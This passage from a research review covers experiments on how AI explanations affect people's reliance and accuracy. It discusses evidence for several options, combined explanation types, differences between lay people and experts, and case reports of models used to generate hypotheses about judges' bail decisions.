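The reliance figures can be used to check people's accuracy. Le and colleagues' formula for overreliance counts every wrong answer on the six houses that the AI got wrong, so it also gives people's accuracy on those houses. Over all 12 houses, people with evidence for all three prices were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those with a prediction and 52 percent for those with unlabelled evidence. The gain over a prediction is less than one extra house in 12. The researchers' written definition of overreliance is narrower than their formula, counting only wrong answers that match the AI's. If they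 calculated it that way, these accuracy percentages are upper limits.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their answers and analysed only what they wrote. On 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Several noticed that two prices had similar support and said they were unsure.

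Using the evidence more also exposed this group to errors in it. For one house, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the group chose medium, but the actual price was high. Withholding the recommendation doesn't protect people from a mistaken model, since the evidence for every option comes from that model.

### A similar experiment that found no benefit

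Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement from evaluative AI. The 375 participants, all in Germany, each read 20 facts about four people, such as their age and whether they had a degree. They then estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants saw the evidence from SHAP as bar charts with a written summary.

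| Help from the AI | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier score here compares the estimated probability of a high income with the outcome, so always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people without help.

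Kornowicz considers evidence on request the version closest to Miller's proposal, because people choose what to look at. Only 63 percent of that group opened all the evidence for all four people, and most who opened both sides did so within a few seconds. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the facts on average, while those with AI mentioned between 1.6 and 2.0. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even when it made no recommendation.

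#### Why the two results differ

The results disagree less than the conclusions do. In Kornowicz's experiment, the group that always saw the evidence, which most resembles Le's, scored better than the group with a recommendation and evidence (0.185 against 0.201, where lower is better). Le and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. But Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates each, so individual scores are noisy. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.03 either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

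The number of possible answers probably matters too. When the only answers are high and low income, evidence against one is evidence for the other. Kornowicz's groups therefore saw the same evidence with and without the recommendation, so comparing them tests only the effect of removing the recommendation. In the house-price experiment, people without a prediction also saw evidence about two more options.

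The AI was also more accurate in Kornowicz's experiment, where it would have judged 75 percent of the incomes correctly, compared with half of the houses. Hiding a recommendation does more harm when the recommendation is usually right, and people who saw only a recommendation had the best average score in that experiment.

Kornowicz points to other differences, including larger rewards, a more objective question and the written summaries. These seem less likely to explain the lack of benefit, since they should have helped people use the evidence well.

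A newer experiment with two possible answers also found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation.

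Benk and Miller argue that recommendations nevertheless did harm by creating a "hidden bias", which lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. This threshold fell significantly in all three groups with a recommendation, by 0.19 to 0.34, while the fall of 0.09 in the group with evidence alone was not significant. But people without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, where 0 would be neutral, so they were already very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That might be dangerous in a forensic investigation, where a false match could ruin someone's life, but it could be an improvement in a screening test for a treatable disease.

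### Reporting illegal posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit so far. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must let users report illegal content, and users must give reasons for their reports. The researchers built a mock social network on which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts and chose the provision of German law that each post violated.

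One group had no AI. The second saw one recommended provision with a short justification, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions with no recommendation. Each person's feed contained two illegal posts. In the two groups with AI, the researchers made the AI right about one post and wrong about the other.

| | One recommendation | Arguments on several provisions |
|---|---|---|
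| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people given arguments on several provisions were more accurate by 28 percentage points. When it was right, they were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not significant. Sekwenz and colleagues also tested whether the two groups' accuracy was equivalent to within five points, and the data did not show that it was. The arguments may therefore reduce accuracy when the AI is right.

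People resisted the planted errors even though the researchers had given the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down the alternatives. However, some of the alternatives had only minimal or placeholder text, so participants weren't always comparing fully argued options, which a real system might offer.

Several sets of arguments helped most when the AI favoured a wrong provision that was close in meaning to the right one, such as public incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. In those cases, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high as with one recommendation. When the AI favoured a provision unrelated to the post, the ratio estimated from the same statistical model was about 0.8, which means no advantage. People usually noticed such errors even with a single recommendation.

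Better choices did not lead to better reports in other respects. Two trained raters found no reliable difference among the three groups in the quality of people's written reasons, including how many of the required legal elements they covered. People didn't become more restrained either. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 92 percent of those with several sets of arguments chose a severe penalty, such as removing the post, compared with 81 percent of those with one recommendation, though the difference was not significant.

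The accuracy results compare only the two groups with AI, so they cannot show whether the arguments helped people find the right provision or whether people did better only because they weren't given a misleading recommendation, as seems to have happened with the hotel reviews.

Taken with the other experiments, the result suggests that evidence on several options is most useful when there are more than two. Accuracy rose somewhat in the house-price and legal tasks, which had more than two possible answers, but not in the hotel-review, income and word-puzzle tasks, which had two each. That makes sense, because someone who rejects one of two answers is left with the other, while someone who rejects one of several still needs help choosing. But the AI was also wrong half the time in the two tasks that show a gain, and less often in the other three, so the error rate may be what matters.

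### How often the AI has to be wrong

The figures from the legal task make it possible to estimate when several options are worth showing. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The percentage of right decisions is then

- with one recommendation: 86.7 × (1 − e) + 46.0 × e
- with several options: 82.0 × (1 − e) + 74.0 × e

Showing people several options instead of one raises their accuracy by 28 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4.7 points when the AI is right. If e is the AI's error rate, the two designs give equal accuracy when 28e = 4.7(1 − e), which gives e = 4.7/32.7, or about 14 percent. If the AI is wrong more often than that, people make more right decisions with several options.

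| The AI is wrong in | One recommendation | Several options | Always accepting the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 66% right | 78% right | 50% right |
| 30% | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| 14% | 81% | 81% | 86% |
| 5% | 85% | 82% | 95% |

The break-even point is very uncertain, mainly because the estimated loss of 4.7 points has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. If the true loss were 13 points, showing several options would break even only if the AI were wrong in about 32 percent of cases. If there were no loss, several options would be better at any error rate. For the house prices, with a gain of about 21 points and a loss of about 7, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 24 percent.

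Always accepting the AI's answer (last column) is more accurate than showing a person several options unless the AI is wrong in more than about 20 percent of cases. It is more accurate than showing one recommendation up to an error rate of about 22 percent. On these figures, showing a person a single recommendation and letting them decide is never the most accurate arrangement. A person may still have to decide for legal or ethical reasons, in which case the relevant comparison is between the first two columns.

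#### What happens as models improve

As models become more accurate, the average benefit of showing several options shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. With an AI that is wrong in 2 percent of cases, several options would prevent about 6 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and cause about 46. Showing several options would also slow people down, but it could still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the recommendation is to operate on a patient.

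The break-even point may also move. Better models will presumably make fewer absurd errors, so a larger share of their errors will be plausible, and several sets of arguments helped most against plausible errors. People may also become less alert if the AI is rarely wrong. In the experiment it was wrong about one of the two illegal posts, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would treat a system that had been right for months.

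Designs that only make people more sceptical of an AI will do worse as the AI becomes more accurate. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time, and people who overrode its advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one chatbot answer when the model is right more than 90 percent of the time, and two when it is less accurate. That threshold is close to the break-even point for the legal task, but their data don't clearly support it. When they used their results to simulate chatbots of different accuracy, two passages improved comprehension more as accuracy rose. They base the recommendation mainly on the argument that a second answer from a very accurate model is more likely to mislead people than to correct the first.

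#### Showing alternatives only when the AI is unsure

A system could show several options only when the model's confidence is low. A model that is wrong in 5 percent of cases overall might be wrong in 30 percent of its low-confidence cases. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using evaluative AI in this selective way.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with a brief explanation of each. They picked 191 questions on which the model had low confidence, covering subjects from science to spotting deception. On the questions they used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 percent without help to 38.3 percent with it. The model alone got 37.7 percent.

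Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. No group saw only the most likely answer, so the experiment does not show whether the second answer helped.

The model was wrong on more than 60 percent of the questions where its confidence was lowest, so choosing cases by confidence did find many errors. But Xu and colleagues found that over the full set of questions, its confidence was similarly distributed for right and wrong answers. A system that shows alternatives only when its confidence is low would therefore give people a single answer in many of the cases where it is wrong with high confidence.

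## Experiments on mixed kinds of explanation and different users

A system can also combine several kinds of explanation for one prediction, for example by highlighting parts of a photograph, showing similar photographs and adding a paragraph of text. This might help because the kinds complement each other, so that a person who sees them all makes better decisions, or because different people need different kinds. In experiments, extra kinds of explanation have often made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence that different people need different kinds is suggestive at best.

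### Highlights, similar images or both

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) ran the most direct test of combining different kinds of explanation, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI's suggestion was right for 7 of the 12 photographs.

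One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a SHAP feature attribution, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model. A third group saw the two training images the model treated as most similar to the photograph, and a fourth saw those two images with SHAP highlights added.

| What people saw with the suggestion | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
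|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups that saw similar images adopted significantly more of the AI's right answers than the group that saw only highlights. But they gave up significantly more of their own right answers than the group with no explanation. The group that saw both highlights and similar images did not differ significantly from the group that saw only similar images. Casolin and colleagues did not report a trust questionnaire, but people's confidence in their own answers rose by about 0.2 points out of 5 in every group, including the one with no explanation.

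In another part of the experiment, people saw an explanation without the AI's prediction and had to guess what the prediction was. When the prediction was wrong, good examples made their guesses about 34 percentage points more accurate than good highlights did. So the examples helped people work out the AI's answer but didn't help them notice that it was wrong. A picture of the wrong species that closely resembles the bird makes a wrong suggestion look plausible.

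The combined explanation repeated much of the same information by design, because the highlights marked features that the photograph and the similar images shared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about kinds of explanation that add new information. Casolin and colleagues contrast their result with Robbemond and colleagues' finding that explanations combining different modes of presentation did improve people's decisions.

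### Explanations for doctors and mushroom pickers

Extra explanation can harm patients if it makes doctors more confident when they are wrong. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's rating. For another 12, they also saw the model's scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the remaining 12 they saw the scores and a typical example image for each feature. The model was wrong about half of the nodules.

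When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with scores and example images together. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with both than with the rating alone, while scores on their own made little difference. Their confidence in the model hardly changed with the amount of explanation when the model was right, but tended to rise with it when the model was wrong.

This result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it, because there were only six radiologists and they saw different nodules with each type of output. They also worked from a single flat image instead of the three-dimensional scans they were used to, which may have made them more willing to defer. They never saw example images without scores, so the study can't show whether the combination was worse than the images alone.

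A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnoses, and with the AI's diagnoses explained by text and marked regions of the image. The explanations significantly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system compared with the AI's diagnoses alone. The phases came in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to these increases. Higher trust is also useful only when the AI's diagnosis is correct.

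*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an experiment in which Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people whether the mushrooms in photographs were edible. Everyone saw an app's ranking of likely species. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that were important to the prediction and, for each species in the ranking, the most similar picture in the model's data. This group made significantly more correct decisions than those who saw only the ranking. Explanations also improved decisions when the experiment was repeated with 328 visitors to an arts festival.

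No group in the mushroom experiment saw only the heat map or only the pictures, so the benefit may have come from just one of them. The pictures seem the more likely source, because they let the mushroom pickers compare the mushroom with every candidate species. This gave them evidence on several possible answers, as evaluative AI does. In the bird experiment, the similar images were mostly of the species the AI had suggested, so most of the bird watchers' evidence was for that one answer.

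### A dashboard or a conversation

Showing every kind of explanation at once takes up space and attention, so some systems let users open the ones they want. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was 70 percent accurate.

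The dashboard offered five kinds of explanation: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, a chart of how one feature generally affects predictions, the path through a decision tree, and a tool for testing changes to the application. One version of the assistant offered the same five in reply to set questions. Another used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to answer whatever people typed. A control group saw the AI's advice with no explanation, and a fifth group used a tailored version of the assistant.

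| Group | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Assistant with set questions | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Assistant using GPT-4 | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

People who used the dashboard or either assistant agreed with the AI significantly more often than the control group did, and gave up more of their own right answers. They gave up significantly more right answers with the GPT-4 assistant than with the dashboard. People who used the assistant with set questions also adopted more of the AI's right answers than the control group did, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the groups. People with the GPT-4 assistant spent almost three times as long as the control group, for no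 clear gain.

Stated trust changed less than reliance. Only one of three trust scales was significantly higher than in the control group, and only for the dashboard and the assistants with set questions. That scale measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed. According to the paper's abstract, the conversational assistant led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the features that most influenced the model.

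He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. That would fit the results, since exploring a model for half an hour could easily feel like checking its advice. But no participant saw only one kind of explanation, so one good attribution might have increased reliance as much as five kinds did.

### Adding text to charts

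Charts of feature attributions can be hard to read, but a language model can describe them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such descriptions in an experiment with 128 people and seven scenarios, from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart both with and without a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised average ratings of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

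The gains appeared in all seven scenarios. But participants made no decisions, so the experiment did not measure reliance or accuracy and can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The texts sometimes gave people a separate reason for trust. The one about circuit boards mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent, which could increase trust even in someone who still couldn't read the chart.

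A statistical analysis by Truss and colleagues links 0.24 points of the trust gain to better understanding, but participants reported both their trust and their understanding themselves. Someone who felt more at ease with the text might have rated both higher without understanding the model any better.

Other experiments show why such ratings can't replace measures of people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0 percent right alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

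But text can improve decisions on other tasks. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
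| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which is rare in these experiments. Each group had only 20 people, but the advantage in accuracy was large and significant. On the puzzles, by contrast, there was no significant difference in a separate comparison of 100 people between the AI's answer alone and the answer with text, a heat map or probabilities. One possible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, whereas checking a description of a visual pattern takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

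Presenting the same information in a different format seems to matter less. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust a virtual egg cooker with advice from an optimisation program. People succeeded more often and in fewer attempts with a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text than with no explanation, and the three formats worked about equally well. The explanations were about which settings to change rather than a prediction, but the result gives designers little reason to show the same advice in several formats.

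### People like different explanations

The idea that explanations should suit the user combines three claims: different people prefer different explanations, different people make better decisions with different explanations, and people who can choose will pick the one that helps them. Evidence for the first claim is the easiest to find. Even among the six radiologists, five said the feature scores helped them judge malignancy, while three said the example images did.

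People do not always do best with the explanations they prefer. Casolin and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues in which people often found feature-based explanations easier to use but were more accurate with examples. In the recourse experiment, most of the career counsellors preferred pairs of counterfactuals, but the pairs sometimes led them to slower plans.

People sometimes performed best with the explanations they preferred. On the law school questions, the language model's explanations had the highest ratings and led to the most right answers. On the visual puzzles, people found the probabilities clearest, and the group that saw them had the highest accuracy, though not by a significant margin. The same format did best in one task and worst in the other, which suggests that a designer should consider the task before the user's tastes.

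### Do beginners and experts need different explanations?

The claim about performance holds only if the best explanation for one group differs from the best one for another. It isn't enough that an explanation helps one group more, because if text worked best for everyone but helped beginners most, everyone should still get text.

The most relevant data come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In it, 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of the photographs. Each person saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one kind of explanation: a heat map, similar images or a text from a language model. Lay people were right 69.7 percent of the time without AI and 75.8 percent with it.

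| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse with text than with the prediction alone. Xu and colleagues describe lay people as trusting the text more, but they inferred this from people's decisions, so in this report's terms it is a finding about reliance.

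The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by an average of about 21 percentage points, from 11.5 percent. The gain was 25.8 points for those who saw only the prediction and confidence, and 17.7 points for those who also saw a text explanation, the least helpful kind.

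The order is therefore reversed, as the claim requires, with text the best for lay people and the worst for physicians. But the difference between text and the prediction alone was not significant among physicians, and overall accuracy among lay people did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone, which is true of the averages but could be due to chance.

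#### Are experts harder to mislead?

Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, but a simpler explanation is that the physicians had few right answers to lose. Without AI, they put the right condition first in only about one case in nine, whereas lay people started at about 70 percent accuracy. Accuracy would also stay the same if the AI misled a physician into replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

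To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Such participants were significantly more common among students than among physicians, by about 7 percentage points after adjustment. But someone who knows less dermatology will solve fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong, even without deferring to it. Each person saw only two or three such cases, so the measure can't easily distinguish ignorance from deference.

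In other studies, experts were not always harder to mislead. Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than other people by good examples supporting a wrong suggestion. In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, the effects of examples on reliance appeared only among people who were already good at identifying birds. In the dermatology study, the share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and text before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

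Experts may also benefit from text, so a rule that they should see only predictions would be premature. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three kinds of output for 101 radiologists: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, and a diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. Truss and colleagues cite medical research in which such reasoning improved diagnoses compared with a model's standard output.

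The two groups differed most clearly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Text explanations improved the match for physicians, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, text explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong. The improvement for physicians may be worth some loss in accuracy, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a specialist.

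#### Should lay people get text?

Xu and colleagues advise designers to put safety before persuasiveness for the public, and suggest similar images as one alternative to text. Their figures don't clearly support this advice. Compared with the prediction alone, text raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the same break-even calculation as for the reports of illegal posts, text would give lay people more right answers as long as the AI was wrong in less than about 42 percent of cases.

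Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often text explanations lead people to ignore a melanoma, which a developer would need to know before choosing them for the public. Similar images are not clearly safer, because wrong predictions reduced accuracy more among people who saw them than among people who saw a heat map or no explanation.

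#### Personality and other traits

Users differ in personality and other characteristics as well as expertise. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a survey of research on systems that recommend things such as films, collected 165 findings from 31 papers on how users' characteristics change the effect of explanations. Of these, 107 concerned personality. There were too few findings on each trait and outcome for the survey to establish an effect for any of them.

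Some traits predict how people respond to AI in general. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who were more inclined to trust automation reported more trust and understanding, and relied on the AI more. This alone doesn't justify giving them a different kind of explanation, since it could equally be a reason to give them a warning.

Experience with explanation tools may also matter. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the added text raised ratings most among people who had used such tools least. These people are the obvious audience for the text, but they may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

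### Does choosing help?

Offering a choice of explanations improves decisions only if people tend to pick the kind that helps them more. Suppose half of a bank's loan officers make 80 percent of their decisions correctly with text and 70 percent with charts, and the other half do the reverse. Giving everyone the same format yields an average of 75 percent. If officers choose for themselves and 90 percent of them pick their better format, the average rises to 79 percent. If only half do, it stays at 75 percent, and if fewer than half do, it falls below what a single format would achieve.

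None of the experiments described here tested whether giving people the kind of explanation they prefer affects overreliance or underreliance. People with the dashboard could choose what to open, but that experiment had no group that received the same explanations without a choice. To test this properly, researchers would ask everyone which kind they prefer, give some people that kind and others a kind picked at random, and measure overreliance and underreliance in both groups.

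The fifth group in the loan experiment came closest to testing tailored explanations. After making their first decision, these 61 people named the three features that had mattered most to them. The assistant then steered them towards explanations of how those features affected the AI's prediction. He and colleagues based this on Miller's evaluative AI, although the assistant still came with a recommendation. Tailoring made no significant difference to trust or reliance compared with the ordinary assistant, which had set questions. People with the tailored assistant had an accuracy of 64 percent, compared with 67 percent, and kept 26 percent of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 23 percent.

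The tailored assistant changed which features people looked at but offered the same five kinds of explanation as before, so its failure doesn't rule out a benefit from matching the kind of explanation to the person. The assistant also drew attention to features people already considered important. Someone who has overlooked missed payments might gain more from an assistant that points them out.

A system could instead learn from results which kind of explanation helps each user. Xu and colleagues propose systems that adapt to how readily a person defers to the AI, for example by asking for a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion changes the person's mind. Choosing an explanation format this way would require a lot of data. To tell reliably whether one loan officer is right 80 percent of the time with text and 70 percent with charts, a bank would need roughly 300 decisions in each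 format, all with known outcomes. Comparing groups, such as new and experienced officers, is more practical because the bank can pool many people's decisions.

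## Case reports of scientists forming hypotheses from several explanations

None of the AI experiments on counterfactuals, competing answers or mixed kinds of explanation counted the hypotheses people formed. The evidence that several explanations help scientists comes almost entirely from case reports, in which researchers describe how they got from a model to a hypothesis. Some of these hypotheses have passed demanding tests. But case reports don't include a second team working from a single explanation, so they can't show that such a team would have missed the same hypotheses.

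### What predicts a judge's decision

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, give the most fully documented case. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained models to predict the decisions of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who jailed 23.3 percent of defendants. One model used records such as the current charge and criminal history, and another used only the defendant's mugshot.

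The mugshot was surprisingly informative. Given one jailed and one released defendant, the two models combined ranked the jailed one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The mugshot model alone did so 62.5 percent of the time, which accounts for 12.5 of the 28 points above chance, or about 45 percent. By another measure of accuracy, its share was about a quarter. These figures measure how well the models predict judges' decisions, not whether the defendants were dangerous.

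Sex, age, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about the judge accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in the mugshot model's predictions. The rest had to be error or something researchers had not yet identified.

A heat map was little help in naming the facial feature behind a model's prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a model that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective heat map shows only where to look, not how the face would have to change to alter the prediction.

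They therefore used counterfactuals. They trained an image generator on mugshots and used it to alter artificial faces until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. In one example, it rose from 13 to 41 percent. The generator kept the altered faces realistic, whereas changing pixels directly to raise the prediction produced images that no longer looked like faces.

Researchers who interpret pictures of altered faces themselves may see whatever they already believe, so Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 54 online participants to study them instead. Each participant saw 50 pairs of altered faces, guessed which defendant the judge would jail and was told the right answer. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. Other participants, who saw pairs of real mugshots, reached only 51.4 percent.

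The participants then described the differences they had seen, and nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Another 343 people rated real mugshots for grooming. Their ratings were related to the model's predictions, which suggests that the first group had not imagined the difference, but grooming accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation.

### Removing the first answer to find a second

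To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. They matched each jailed defendant in the training data with a released one who had the same grooming rating and a similar skin tone, which was correlated with the grooming rating. A model trained on these pairs can't use grooming to tell the two apart, so it has to use something else. Russell's method for generating diverse counterfactuals similarly forbids a change once it has appeared in an earlier counterfactual.

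When 52 new participants saw faces altered with this second model, about 22 percent mentioned a fuller or heavier face. Judges were more likely to release defendants with this feature, just as they were more likely to release well-groomed defendants.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who named it | nearly 40% | about 22% |
| Share of variation in the model's predictions | 2.5% | 3.8% |
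| Share of variation in judges' decisions | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gap in jailing rate between the top and bottom quarters of defendants | 5.5 points | 7 points |

The two features together accounted for 6 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, and adding the known features raised this to 27 percent. Most of what the model had found therefore remained unnamed. The shares for judges' decisions look tiny partly because those decisions are hard to predict. All the known and new features together accounted for only 2.2 percent of the variation in them.

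The second feature, a heavy face, was the stronger one, so a team that stopped after one round would have found only the weaker hypothesis. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the order of discovery depends on what people notice as well as on what matters. When they included both features and all the known ones in the same analysis, the estimated effect of a heavy face on judges' decisions hardly changed, while the effect of grooming fell by half and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

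This is the best evidence in the case reports that a second explanation can add something. But nobody repeated the first round without holding grooming constant as a comparison, and some people might have named face shape anyway after seeing more pictures.

#### Tests of the two features

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not examine 19,009 of the cases until the journal had accepted their article. They had tried many models, and a result can look good simply because it is the best of many attempts. The main findings were similar in the held-out cases, some of which came from a later period, but all the cases came from the same county.

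They also ran an experiment in which participants decided whether to jail defendants. They randomly altered the defendants' faces to look more or less groomed, or fuller or thinner. With the charge and criminal record held equal, participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. This supports the idea that appearance itself affects decisions, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical, so only an experiment in real courts could settle the question.

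The hypotheses also seem to have been new to people who work in the courts. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on, nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The procedure would have visibly failed if participants had named unrelated things, if the new ratings hadn't matched the model's predictions, or if the pattern had disappeared in the held-out cases. One success doesn't show how often it would fail on other problems, a question Ludwig and Mullainathan leave to future research.

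### When one variable can stand in for another

When the data consist of named variables instead of photographs, researchers can study many good models at once. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a variable by how much worse it predicts when that variable's values are swapped between cases. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the lowest is well above zero, every good model of that kind relies on the variable, and if the highest is close to zero, none of them relies on it much.

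An invented example shows why the range matters. A researcher wants to know why borrowers default and has two facts about each of 1,000 borrowers.

| | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job and missed rent | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Lost a job only | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Missed rent only | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Neither | 450 | 90 (20%) |

Four simple rules predict default equally well, and no other rule based on these two facts does better. The last two columns show how many percentage points the error rate rises when the researcher shuffles one variable among the borrowers.

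| Predict default if the borrower | Wrong predictions | Reliance on job loss | Reliance on missed rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost a job | 23% | 27 | 0 |
| missed rent | 23% | 0 | 27 |
| did both | 23% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| did either | 23% | 13.5 | 13.5 |

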